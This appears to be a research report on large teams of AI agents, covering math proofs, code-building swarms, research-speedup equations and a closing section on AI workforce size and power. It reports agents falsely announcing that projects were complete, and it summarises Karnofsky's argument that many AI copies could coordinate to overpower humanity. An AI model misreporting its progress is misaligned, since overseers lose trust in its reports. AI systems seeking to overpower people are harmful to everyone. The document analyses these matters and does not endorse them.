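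Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's effort relied heavily on an earlier strategy by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The strategy builds a breakdown out of infinitely many well-behaved layers. By 2023 they had proved that a version of the Euler equations breaks down under an irregular outside force, but the prize problem requires a smooth force, which their proof did not cover.

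Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic built on the same strategy with help from several AI models. By August 22, ten days before OpenAI's agents started, they had a computer-checked proof of a closely related result about the Euler equations with an outside force. They took much longer than OpenAI's large team did, and Quanta Magazine quotes Buckmaster as saying that progress had been slow for most of the past year.

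### How long would one agent have needed?

If 10,000 agents each worked for 88 hours, they put in 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of one agent's time. They produced 130 billion output tokens, an average of about 13 million per agent, and sent 2.7 million messages, or about one for every 48,000 output tokens.

Cutting 100 years to 88 hours would be a 10,000-fold speedup. That is a rough upper bound, because one agent could in principle do the team's work sequentially. The team would have reached it only if every agent ran the whole time and no work was wasted.

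Many of the agents probably started late on Navier–Stokes. The Euler solution took about 50 hours, so agents that switched afterwards had at most 38 hours left. If the whole group had switched then, it would have put in 380,000 agent-hours, or 43 years of work for one agent, and the speedup would be at most about 4,300.

Repeated ideas and unnecessary dead ends lower the figure further. If one agent could have found the proof in a tenth of the 880,000 hours, it would have needed ten years, and the speedup was 1,000. If it needed only a hundredth, that would be one year and a speedup of 100. OpenAI's account doesn't include a single-agent run for comparison, so it can't be used to narrow this range. A single agent might also never have found the proof.

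The token count gives another estimate. At 65 tokens per second, the speed of OpenAI's coding model before the company built a faster one, a single agent would need 63 years to write 130 billion tokens. At the faster model's 1,000 tokens per second, it would need four years.

The Euler team put in about 5,000 agent-hours, the equivalent of one agent working for seven months. The Navier–Stokes group used up to 176 times as many. The comparison doesn't show what a hundred times more agents can add, because the problems differ in difficulty and the larger group also had the Euler solution to read and a better model for part of the run.

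### Cursor: from locks to planners and workers

Cursor's record is more useful for understanding failures, because Wilson Lin, who began the research as a side project, has described the designs that did not work. *Towards self-driving codebases* says the project started with a single agent that had to build a web browser from scratch. The agent lost track of what it was doing and kept announcing success when it was far from finished. Lin then asked whether ten times as much computing could produce ten times as much useful output.

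In the first team, all the agents had equal status. Each one checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task, and locked the file while updating it. Agents held the lock for too long or failed to release it, so they spent most of their time waiting. Lin estimates in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that 20 agents produced as much as two or three would. In the Universal Scalability Law, waiting alone would have this effect if σ were 0.3 to 0.5, which would limit any number of agents to little more than three times the output of one.

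Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected an agent's change only if another agent had altered the file since that agent read it. This reduced waiting, but with nobody in charge, the agents made small, safe changes and avoided the difficult parts of the browser.

Separate roles solved many of these problems. A planner laid out the work, an executor handed it to workers, and a judge decided whether another round was necessary. However, the system had to wait for the slowest worker. Cursor therefore combined the planner and executor in one agent that ran continuously, but planning, researching, delegating, reviewing and merging were too much for that agent. It began to do the workers' jobs itself, start only a few narrow tasks, and claim that the project was complete.

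In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can hand part of the goal to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker takes one task and works on its own copy of the program without contacting other workers. It then sends the planner that requested the task a single report of its results, concerns and unexpected findings. Cursor also removed an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's changes, because the work of hundreds of workers had to pass through it.

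Bottlenecks also came from rules and equipment. When Cursor required every commit (a saved set of changes) to be free of errors, one small mistake could halt the whole system, as many agents left their tasks to fix it and got in each other's way. Cursor found it better to accept a small, steady rate of errors and fix them before release. Hundreds of agents compiling the browser on one machine also overloaded its disk. In a later run, splitting the program into many self-contained packages greatly reduced the time spent waiting on compilation, and the work went several times as fast.

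The browser swarm ran for about a week and wrote more than a million lines of code, peaking at about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin reports that the design scales linearly in tokens, which measure how much the agents write rather than how much of it is useful. The browser was a proof of concept that "fell far short of polished software", as Lin wrote in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* in July 2026.

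### Rebuilding SQLite

By then Cursor had run a more informative test comparing its old swarm with an improved one. Both swarms used the same models and had the same amount of time to write SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust. They worked from the 835-page manual, without access to the internet or to SQLite's own code or tests. Lin graded the programs on millions of database queries with known answers, and did not tell the agents about this test.

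Cursor had to pause one of the old swarm's runs, with the model Grok 4.5 in every role, before it reached two hours. The new swarm ran for the full four hours:

| Grok 4.5 runs | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in about two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts in the whole run | more than 70,000 | fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
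| Packages in the program | 54 | 9 |

The old swarm's planners duplicated each other's work, which left the program with three separate SQL packages. The swarm was 70 times as productive when measured by commits, but Lin suspects that most of those commits were busywork.

The new swarm seems to have avoided conflicts mainly by making fewer changes. If it kept the same pace for four hours, it made about 2,000 commits, so it may have had as many as one conflict for every two commits. The old swarm had about one per commit, only twice that rate.

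Several rules helped prevent pointless changes. Planners had to make design decisions themselves and could not let two branches of the tree decide the same question. They recorded the decisions in shared documents, and any code that depended on a decision had to refer to its document. When two agents' changes collided, a third agent merged them. When a file grew so large that agents kept colliding in it, a worker could flag it, and the system blocked further changes until another agent split it up.

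Cursor tried four combinations of models. After four hours, the new swarm's programs answered 73–85% of the queries correctly, compared with 11–77% for the old swarm's. All the new swarm's programs later reached 100%. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner, both swarms eventually passed the whole test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one used 9,908, so lines of code are a poor measure of what a team has achieved.

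The total cost varied mainly with the choice of models. Using GPT-5.5 in every role cost $10,565, including $9,373 for the workers. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as the workers cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers, and the quality was similar. Cursor's expensive planner settles the difficult questions before the cheap workers start, whereas in Garicano's theory of hierarchy the expert sees a problem only after an ordinary worker has failed to solve it.

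Lin suspects that the swarm owes its success less to parallel work than to better use of context. A planner's context never fills up with details, and a worker can devote its whole context to one narrow task. If so, a single agent that did the same tasks in turn, with a fresh context for each, might produce equally good work but take longer. Cursor ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone, but graded those runs only informally and drew no conclusions about their quality.

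### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini describes assigning sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions. The team had no orchestrator, and the agents did not message each other directly. Whenever an agent finished a task, the software started a new session with an empty context, so the agents kept progress notes for later sessions.

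These agents also used locks, but with better results than Cursor's. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file named after the task to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second one choose another. Each lock held up only agents that wanted that task, while Cursor's lock covered the file that every agent needed.

The arrangement worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could fix a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was one enormous task. Having 16 agents did not help, because every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

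Carlini used GCC, an established compiler, to divide the work again. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel worked, Claude's compiler had handled its share of the files correctly. If it failed, the agent could switch more files to GCC to narrow down the fault. Agents could work in parallel again because they now met different bugs in different files. They still had to search for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

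The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines of code and can build Linux for three processor families. In Willison's *The Claude C Compiler*, the compiler expert Chris Lattner calls it "a competent textbook implementation". The programs it compiles run slower than those GCC compiles with all optimisations switched off.

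Carlini thinks the project nearly reached the limit of the model's abilities. New features often broke old ones, and determined attempts to fix the remaining faults mostly failed. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had built a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

### A shared map for Fermat's Last Theorem

Anthropic used a larger team of agents in August 2026 to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. Andrew Wiles published the proof in 1995, so the mathematics was known, but a Lean proof must also include the steps that human readers can skip. Anthropic reports that several early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively.

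They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of all the theorems and shows which ones each proof needs. Agents used the graph to choose their next task and searched it for results they could reuse. A theorem's statement appeared on the graph before its proof, so some agents could work on a major theorem while others proved the results beneath it.

Building on unproved statements is risky because a false one can invalidate everything that depends on it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early.

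Dozens of agents finished in 11 days and wrote about six billion output tokens. They proved about 1,000 theorems a day in the first two days and nearly 4,000 a day in the last five. There was evidently still plenty of work in the graph that agents could do in parallel, though the team did not necessarily become four times as productive, because theorems vary in difficulty.

### What the projects have in common

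| Project | Agents at once | Time | Output tokens | What the agents could build on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | about 10,000 | 88 hours | 130 billion | Published work on related problems |
| Browser | hundreds | about a week | not given | Web standards |
| SQLite | not given | 4 hours to reach 73–85% | not given | An 835-page manual |
| C compiler | 16 | two weeks | 140 million | Test suites and GCC |
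| Fermat | dozens | 11 days | 6 billion | A known proof |

In every project in the table except Navier–Stokes, the agents were rebuilding or translating something that already existed. Such work is much easier to divide because its parts are already known, such as the chapters of a manual or the lemmas of a known proof. The Navier–Stokes agents had to discover which parts the solution would have, and OpenAI instead divided their work by version and approach, which probably wasted more of it.

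Computers could check most of the results, but the agents did not always have those checks while they worked. The compiler team ran tests constantly, and the Fermat project used Lean to check each theorem. But OpenAI describes the Lean check of the Navier–Stokes proof as a later step, and the SQLite agents never saw the test used to grade their work. The browser has no comparable score, so its quality is the hardest to judge.

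The developers could also afford to waste tokens. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes. Willison's estimate of what that work would cost at public prices covers only the tokens the agents wrote. The compiler agents read about 14 tokens for each one they wrote, and if the ratio was similar for OpenAI's agents, an outside customer would pay considerably more than Willison estimated.

### Missing comparisons and missing failures

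None of these developers reports repeating a project with fewer agents, whereas Anthropic's tests compared teams of 1 to 100. Cursor's SQLite test comes closest to a controlled experiment, but it compared two ways of coordinating agents rather than different team sizes. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether the ten-thousandth agent on Navier–Stokes helped a lot, made no difference or hindered the work.

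Companies also have more reason to publicise successes than failures. OpenAI's agents used about 170 billion output tokens on problems other than Navier–Stokes, but the announcement reports a solution to only one of them, Euler. The agents might have solved more if OpenAI had not moved many of them off those problems before they finished. Anthropic does not say how many early attempts at Fermat failed or what the attempts cost, although about 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from them. Cursor wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol in its SQLite test but gave up because the model kept getting stuck in runaway loops.

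A famous problem can be solved by a short burst of work from thousands of agents, but also by months of repeated, expert-guided work with AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge used the second approach, with Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

OpenAI could learn more about the value of its 10,000 agents without repeating the experiment. It could trace each step of the proof back through the agents' messages, much as Xiao and colleagues drew a family tree of the ideas in their robot experiment, and estimate how many agents contributed an idea that made it into the proof. OpenAI's account of the project doesn't include such an estimate.

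## How much faster does research go with more AI researchers?

To estimate how much faster research goes with more researchers, most forecasters of AI progress use an equation that economists developed for human scientists. Its results depend heavily on an exponent that nobody has measured for large teams of AI copies.

### The research equation

The equation goes back to the 1995 paper by Charles Jones that adds all researchers up into one quantity. If *A* is the level of technology and *L* is the number of researchers, technology improves each year by a percentage proportional to

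*A*^(−β) × *L*^λ.

In AI research, *A* usually stands for the quality of software, such as how much work a given set of chips can do.

The parallelization exponent, λ, converts the number of researchers into useful effort, so *n* researchers count as *n*^λ. Below 1, it represents the loss that economists call "stepping on toes", which happens mainly because researchers repeat each other's work. The table shows how many times faster research goes if nothing else changes:

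| Increase in researchers | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 16 | 126 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 times | 251 | 15,849 | 1,000,000 |

A lower λ matters more as the workforce grows. Research with a λ of 0.4 instead of 0.7 would go half as fast with ten times as many researchers, and more than 98% slower with a million times as many.

The other exponent, β, represents ideas getting harder to find. If β = 0.5 and technology becomes four times as advanced, the same researchers improve it half as fast in percentage terms.

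### When better software supplies more researchers

For human researchers, *L* depends on how many people choose the job and get funding. If AI does all the research, better software allows more copies to run on the same chips, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. The pace of progress is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), so progress keeps accelerating if λ is greater than β.

Suppose λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4. Each doubling of software quality makes progress 23% faster, so the next doubling takes 81% as long. If the first takes a year, the second takes just under ten months, and infinitely many doublings would take 5.3 years in total. Software can't improve without limit, so the equation must stop being accurate before then. If the two exponents are swapped, each doubling takes 23% longer than the one before, and the tenth takes six and a half years.

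### Why λ is so uncertain

We can estimate the ratio of λ to β from past growth more reliably than we can estimate either one separately. Suppose the number of researchers doubles every nine months and software quality doubles every six. Software quality can keep doubling at that pace only if the extra researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which requires λ/β to equal 9/6, or 1.5.

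A λ/β ratio of 1.5 fits λ = 0.3 with β = 0.2, but also λ = 0.9 with β = 0.6. Progress would accelerate after full automation in both cases. But a sudden thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress only about 8 times as fast in the first case and about 500 times as fast in the second.

Experiments with teams of different sizes measure λ more directly, but on a much smaller scale. The figures from Gote and colleagues for open-source software teams correspond to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.8. In the robotics experiments by Xiao and colleagues, eight agents were 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast as one, which corresponds to a λ of 0.40 to 0.44. The software figures measure changes to code rather than discoveries, and the robotics figures cover only two tasks. Both describe single projects, whereas Jones's equation describes a whole field, where researchers who would get in each other's way can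 work on different problems. Using either estimate for a million copies also assumes that λ stays the same as the workforce grows.

### Eth and Davidson: has software outpaced its researchers?

Eth and Davidson applied this reasoning to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A software intelligence explosion is a period of ever faster progress that comes from better software, without new chips.

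Eth and Davidson first had to estimate how fast software improves. One study found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every 8 months from 2012 to 2023. Another found that the cost of running models of equal performance halved about every 3.6 months, though part of the drop came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson estimated that efficiency doubled about every six months. Progress was slower in image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 15 or 16 months.

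They then compared software progress with growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that software had probably improved faster. This implies that λ is greater than β, so automated research would accelerate even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

But human researchers also had growing computing power during those years. If some of the progress came from the extra experiments this allowed, crediting it all to the researchers overstates what more of them could do with the same chips. Eth and Davidson see two main obstacles to an explosion, which are that computing power is fixed and that training each new model can take months. They think both can be overcome, partly because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

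### Extra researchers need chips for their experiments

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, add computing power to the equation. Research effort becomes

*L*^α × *C*^(1 − α),

where *C* is the computing power available for experiments and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of researchers relative to chips. The pace of progress depends on this combined effort raised to the power λ. If *C* is fixed, multiplying the number of researchers by *n* therefore speeds up research only by *n*^(λα).

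With λ = 0.7 and α = 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers would make research 126 times as fast if the number of chips for experiments grew in proportion, but only 11 times as fast if it stayed the same.

AI researchers make the shortage worse because they run on chips too. In this formula, the best share of chips to use for running researchers is α, so if α = 0.2, a company should use a fifth of its chips for researchers and the rest for experiments. If it instead used three fifths for researchers, it would have three times as many of them but half as many chips for experiments, and research effort would fall by 28%.

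The formula may still be too optimistic, because it assumes that enough researchers can always make up for a lack of chips. If each useful experiment needs a certain number of chips, and the researchers have already planned as many experiments as the chips can run, another researcher can only help choose better experiments.

### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The copies would do 900 times as much thinking, but the median estimate is that software progress would at first be only 8 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden based this estimate on surveys of AI researchers, a list of specific things the copies could do, and a simple economic model. If the speed of progress is proportional to research effort raised to some power, these figures give an exponent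 of about 0.3.

Whether progress then accelerates depends on the returns to software research,

*r* = λα/β.

Progress speeds up if *r* is greater than 1. Davidson and Houlden estimate that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and give about a 60% chance that progress accelerates. At the median, the acceleration would be gentle. With λ = 0.7 and α = 0.5, each doubling of software quality would take about 4% less time than the one before, so after ten doublings, the time per doubling would be about a third shorter. Most of the speed in this case would come from the initial jump.

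They let *r* fall as software approaches a limit, which they estimate at between 10^6 and 10^16 times the starting efficiency. They give about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They credit software with half of recent AI progress, so achieving three years of progress through software alone requires six years' worth of normal software improvements.

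Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and warn that guesswork affects its results. The model also combines all the reasons for diminishing returns into one number, *r*. If better coordination raised λ by a quarter, a company with *r* = 0.9 would go from slowing to accelerating progress, so uncertainty about coordination alone can reverse the forecast.

### Greenblatt's slow corporation

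Some people find it hard to say how much faster an army of AI researchers would be, but easier to say how badly a company would suffer with fewer, slower people. Greenblatt (2025), in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, uses the second judgement to inform the first. He compares three imaginary companies that have the same total computing power, about 10 million years of work by one H100, an Nvidia AI chip:

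| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median of a leading AI company | Mixed, like a leading AI company | Like the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years stand for one year in which 200,000 copies each think 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its year or less. AutomatedCorp has a similar advantage over NormalCorp, so he expects it to be at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is 20 times.

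Greenblatt allows for heavy losses from parallel work. Going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp multiplies the staff by 5, and going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies it by 50. Both increases multiply useful effort by about three if λ is 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. So in his example, the number of copies contributes much less than their speed.

A commenter on the post objected that a thousand research groups might have the same 20 insights 50 times, and thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a twentyfold one. Someone replied that even if λ is 0.4, having 50 times as many workers speeds up research about as much as making each worker five times as fast, and that these workers would also be 50 times as fast. They chose 0.4 because it was about the most pessimistic figure they had heard, and believed it came from studies of software engineering.

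Another objection is that research methods adapt to the resources available. Today's methods suit companies with a few thousand chips per researcher. SlowCorp's 800 employees would have a week to find a use for 625,000 chips each, and could not complete a normal training run. A company that had always had so many chips and so little time would have developed different methods and would do better. Judging SlowCorp by today's methods therefore makes it look too weak, which exaggerates the expected gain from automation.

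The last row of the table raises a related doubt. NormalCorp has 250 times fewer chips per researcher than SlowCorp, but AutomatedCorp has 2,500 times fewer than NormalCorp. If researchers without chips soon run out of useful things to do, going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should help less than going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp. Greenblatt gives this kind of imbalance little weight because computing power for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in 12 years, and more of it kept helping throughout.

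A critic replied that the number of experiments near the scale of the largest models may be what limits research, and that this number grew much less. Many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, and it is hard to see how anyone could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on a model as weak as GPT-2. A defender of Greenblatt's view answered that researchers still use many methods from the era of small models, so small experiments can't be worthless. AutomatedCorp could also give up about four years of progress and aim for a smaller model, on which it could run many more experiments.

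Much of this disagreement is about whether research is a long chain of steps that must be done in order or has many useful branches that can be explored at once. One commenter suggested drawing simple networks of discoveries to see how much extra workers would help with each network, but another doubted that this would add much to data on how much AI research is already done in parallel.

Greenblatt also assumes that AI researchers will have overcome their lack of variety. Today's copies repeat each other's ideas and make the same mistakes, which suggests that this is a large assumption.

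### Trammell: a ceiling on usable researchers

All these forecasts assume that more researchers always make research faster by a predictable proportion. In *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026), Trammell argues that this can't be right. His example is a robot factory whose engineers are trying to make robots more cheaply. However many engineers join them, the factory's productivity will not double in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test improvements, probably several times over.

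The predicted speedup for large teams depends heavily on the choice of formula. The Push-T result from the robotics experiments fits both a power law with an exponent λ of 0.44 and Amdahl's law with a serial fraction of 31%. For a thousand agents, the power law gives a speedup of 21, while Amdahl's law gives 3.2.

Trammell proposes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs (researchers and their equipment) or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide, coordinate and combine their work. Examples of this technology include better tools for agent teams and a simulator that lets a factory test many changes at once. He thinks researchers were usually the scarcer of the two in the past. Automation could reverse that by increasing their number faster than anyone learns to use them.

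This gives three possible outcomes after AI takes over research:

- Parallelization technology keeps up with the number of researchers. The standard forecast survives.
- It grows more slowly than the number of researchers but stays ahead of the technological frontier. Progress still explodes, but later.
- It grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

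In the earlier example, with λ = 0.7 and β = 0.4, the company can run twice as many copies each time software quality doubles, but it needs only 49% more useful researchers to keep the same pace. If its methods let it use all the new copies, progress speeds up by 23%. If they let it use only 60% more copies than before, progress speeds up by 5%.

Trammell argues that past growth in software can't settle whether an explosion will happen, as Eth and Davidson's method requires, because it reveals little about a ceiling that human research never reached. He does not claim that the ceiling will prevent or even delay an explosion. His model would rule out an explosion on fixed inputs if software had improved more slowly than the number of researchers grew. Since software seems to have improved faster, whether an explosion happens depends on how quickly parallelization technology advances, which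 researchers have barely studied. The ceiling might also be too high to matter during the first few years' worth of progress, which is what Davidson and Houlden forecast.

Trammell considers the sameness of AI copies a severe limitation today. In his example, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he expects that developers will eventually make teams of copies more varied than human teams.

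He suggests giving the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of agents for a fixed time. The time limit matters because a longer project also slows down as the easy ideas run out, and that slowdown would look like a problem with team size. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far they raise the ceiling. The paper also suggests studying past improvements to see which ones researchers could have found at the same time and which only made sense after an earlier one.

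### Three ways to use four research agents

*AREAL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of coordinating a fixed number of research agents. Teams of four agents worked on speeding up kernels, the short programs that do the calculations on a graphics chip. The agents worked independently, shared their findings, or shared them while each followed a different research style with its own knowledge and procedures.

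Each agent worked on the whole problem. In the full system, a leader agent chose the research styles and decided which findings to pass on. It could send an unsolved problem to only one other agent, to keep the whole team from pursuing the same doubtful explanation. It could send solutions to every agent that might need them, along with the conditions under which they had worked.

The table shows how the running time of the finished kernel compared with the result from independent agents. A negative figure means a faster kernel:

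| Model and kernel | Sharing | Sharing with different roles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, first | −9% | −10% |
| GPT-6 Astra, second | −13% | −26% |
| GPT-6 Astra, third | −16% | −27% |
| GPT-6 Astra, fourth | −1% | −2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, first | +31% | −12% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, second | +13% | −25% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, fourth | −11% | −20% |

Luna produced no correct version of the third kernel under any arrangement. Sharing with different roles gave the best result in all seven other cases, while sharing alone made two of Luna's kernels slower. This fits the earlier evidence that agents who read each other's work can lose the variety that made their work useful. But Zhou and colleagues did not repeat their runs, so we don't know how much the results vary by chance, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the roles from the effect of the sharing rules.

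The full system also did better than Codex working alone towards a goal, on all six measures and with both models. The measures included tests of AI research, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The gains varied in size. On a set of 89 command-line tasks, the software the team designed solved two more than the software Codex designed. On seven kernels, the average speedup over the original code rose from 6.3 to 8.6 with Astra and from 1.7 to 2.3 with Luna.

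On the kernels and the research tasks, however, each agent in the team had as much working time as Codex did in total, so the gains came from both better organisation and extra work. The experiment supports Trammell's claim that coordination methods affect how much a given number of researchers can do, but it provides no estimate of λ because Zhou and colleagues did not vary the team's size.

### Naam: more speed but little more intelligence

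The futurist Ramez Naam thinks existing experiments count against the forecasts. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026), he distinguishes between solving problems faster and solving harder problems, and calls the latter intelligence. He accepts that more agents often help with speed. But he finds that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether, so even billions of copies of today's models might not produce repeated breakthroughs.

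Naam compares the measured gains with the gains assumed in forecasting models, scaling each curve so that the gain from one agent to ten equals one unit. The gap is already large at 100 agents and reaches several orders of magnitude at a billion.

Two formulas can show why the gap grows so much. If λ = 0.4, going from one researcher to 100 gains 3.5 times as much as going from one to ten, and going from one to a billion gains about 2,600 times as much. Under the earlier formula for keeping the best of many independent results, these ratios are only 1.6 and 4.

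However, the two curves measure different things. A forecasting model describes how fast technology improves, while a test score measures what share of problems a team can solve and can't rise above 100%. A lab that finds the same improvements in half the time has doubled its pace even if it can't solve any harder problems, and Naam agrees that extra agents can save time. His evidence is therefore stronger against the idea that adding agents can replace insight than against a moderate value of λ for research that today's models can already do.

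He acknowledges that the experimental data are limited and that the returns could change. He proposes to keep tracking how gains grow with the number of agents. He also treats data that Anthropic had just released as a natural experiment, and he made predictions about it. If scores keep rising up to 100 agents, as in Anthropic's team test of Opus 5.5, that would be evidence against a very early limit but not against steep diminishing returns.

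Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, found the argument persuasive but was unsure how much it mattered, because the models are improving so quickly. A company does not need a billion copies of today's model if next year's model can solve the problem alone.

In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, reaches a similar conclusion but relies less on numbers. It argues that using more computing power and agents on a problem brings more loss and repetition, so progress will be closer to linear than explosive.

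### 124 times the tokens, 1.6 times the experiments

Naam says that OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. His figures probably come from the charts in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6. The report describes a rapid rise in the use of coding agents and a record number of experiments per experimenter in August.

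If tokens measured the number of researchers, these figures would imply a λ of only about 0.1. But agents did very little of OpenAI's research at the start of the year, so even a large multiple of their early use is a modest addition to the work people were doing. Until June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked, but by mid-August agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

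If an hour of an agent's time counts as much as an hour of a person's, total labour at most roughly quadrupled, from 1 workday to 4.1. Getting 1.6 times as many experiments from that implies an exponent of about 0.33. This figure is rough. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew, which would have allowed more experiments even without agents, and warns that computing power may become a bigger constraint as other bottlenecks disappear. But the number of experiments doesn't capture any improvement in how well researchers choose them.

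The agents also depended on human supervision, which extra agents cannot speed up. The agents did little high-level planning, and a researcher had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Agent use has kept growing since then. Emberson measured it at customer prices in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, a short analysis for Epoch AI. In August, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November some top researchers were using up to $23,000 worth. Agents could now complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but they still failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

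Those figures come from the follow-up report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). In *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a forum user estimated from the report's charts that researchers' use of agents had risen by about 900% since July. Each contributor was changing about eight times as much code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. This could mean that chips or human decisions now limit the number of experiments, or that researchers switched to fewer, larger ones.

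### Has AI research become faster?

The experiments matter only as a step towards better models, so a more direct test is whether the models are improving faster. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, studied this with access to Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research.

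In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own work, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in late November, The News International reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

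Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's data should reduce confidence in METR's estimate. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, OpenAI's data should also show a large effect. This argument depends on the two companies using their agents in similar ways, and better experiments could still speed up progress even if the number of experiments levels off. METR also saw some evidence that Anthropic barred it from publishing, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

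Neither METR's estimate nor Google's report isolates the effect of running more copies, because the models also became more capable and the companies gained computing power. If Anthropic's pace doubled only because it had more researchers, human and AI, a λ of 0.4 would imply about six times as many researchers, and a λ of 0.1 about a thousand times as many. If the doubling came entirely from more capable models, it could not be used to estimate λ.

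## Do more copies bring wealth and power in proportion?

People expect a huge AI workforce to speed up research. Some also argue that its size alone could make AI systems, or whoever controls them, as rich and powerful as a large country, even if no copy is smarter than a capable person.

### The argument from numbers

In the 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky imagined a model that can do anything a person working remotely can do. He assumed that training it takes 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for one year.

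That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more chips, and could find ways to run more copies on each chip, so they might soon number in the billions. Karnofsky thinks they could build an economy at least as large as the human one. He concludes that if they worked together to overpower humanity, they could succeed.

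Forecasts based on actual hardware now give similar numbers. *Economic impact of AI*, by Epoch AI, estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents using efficient open models. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) expect that such a workforce could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do today. But these agents would be spread across all the world's new hardware, whereas Karnofsky's 300 million copies belong to one developer.

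Estimates of how many digital workers a company could deploy depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives an estimate about 500 times as high as the one it gets by dividing OpenAI's computing power by a human brain's. It also warns that today's AI can't do all the tasks people do, so a digital worker can't fully replace a human one.

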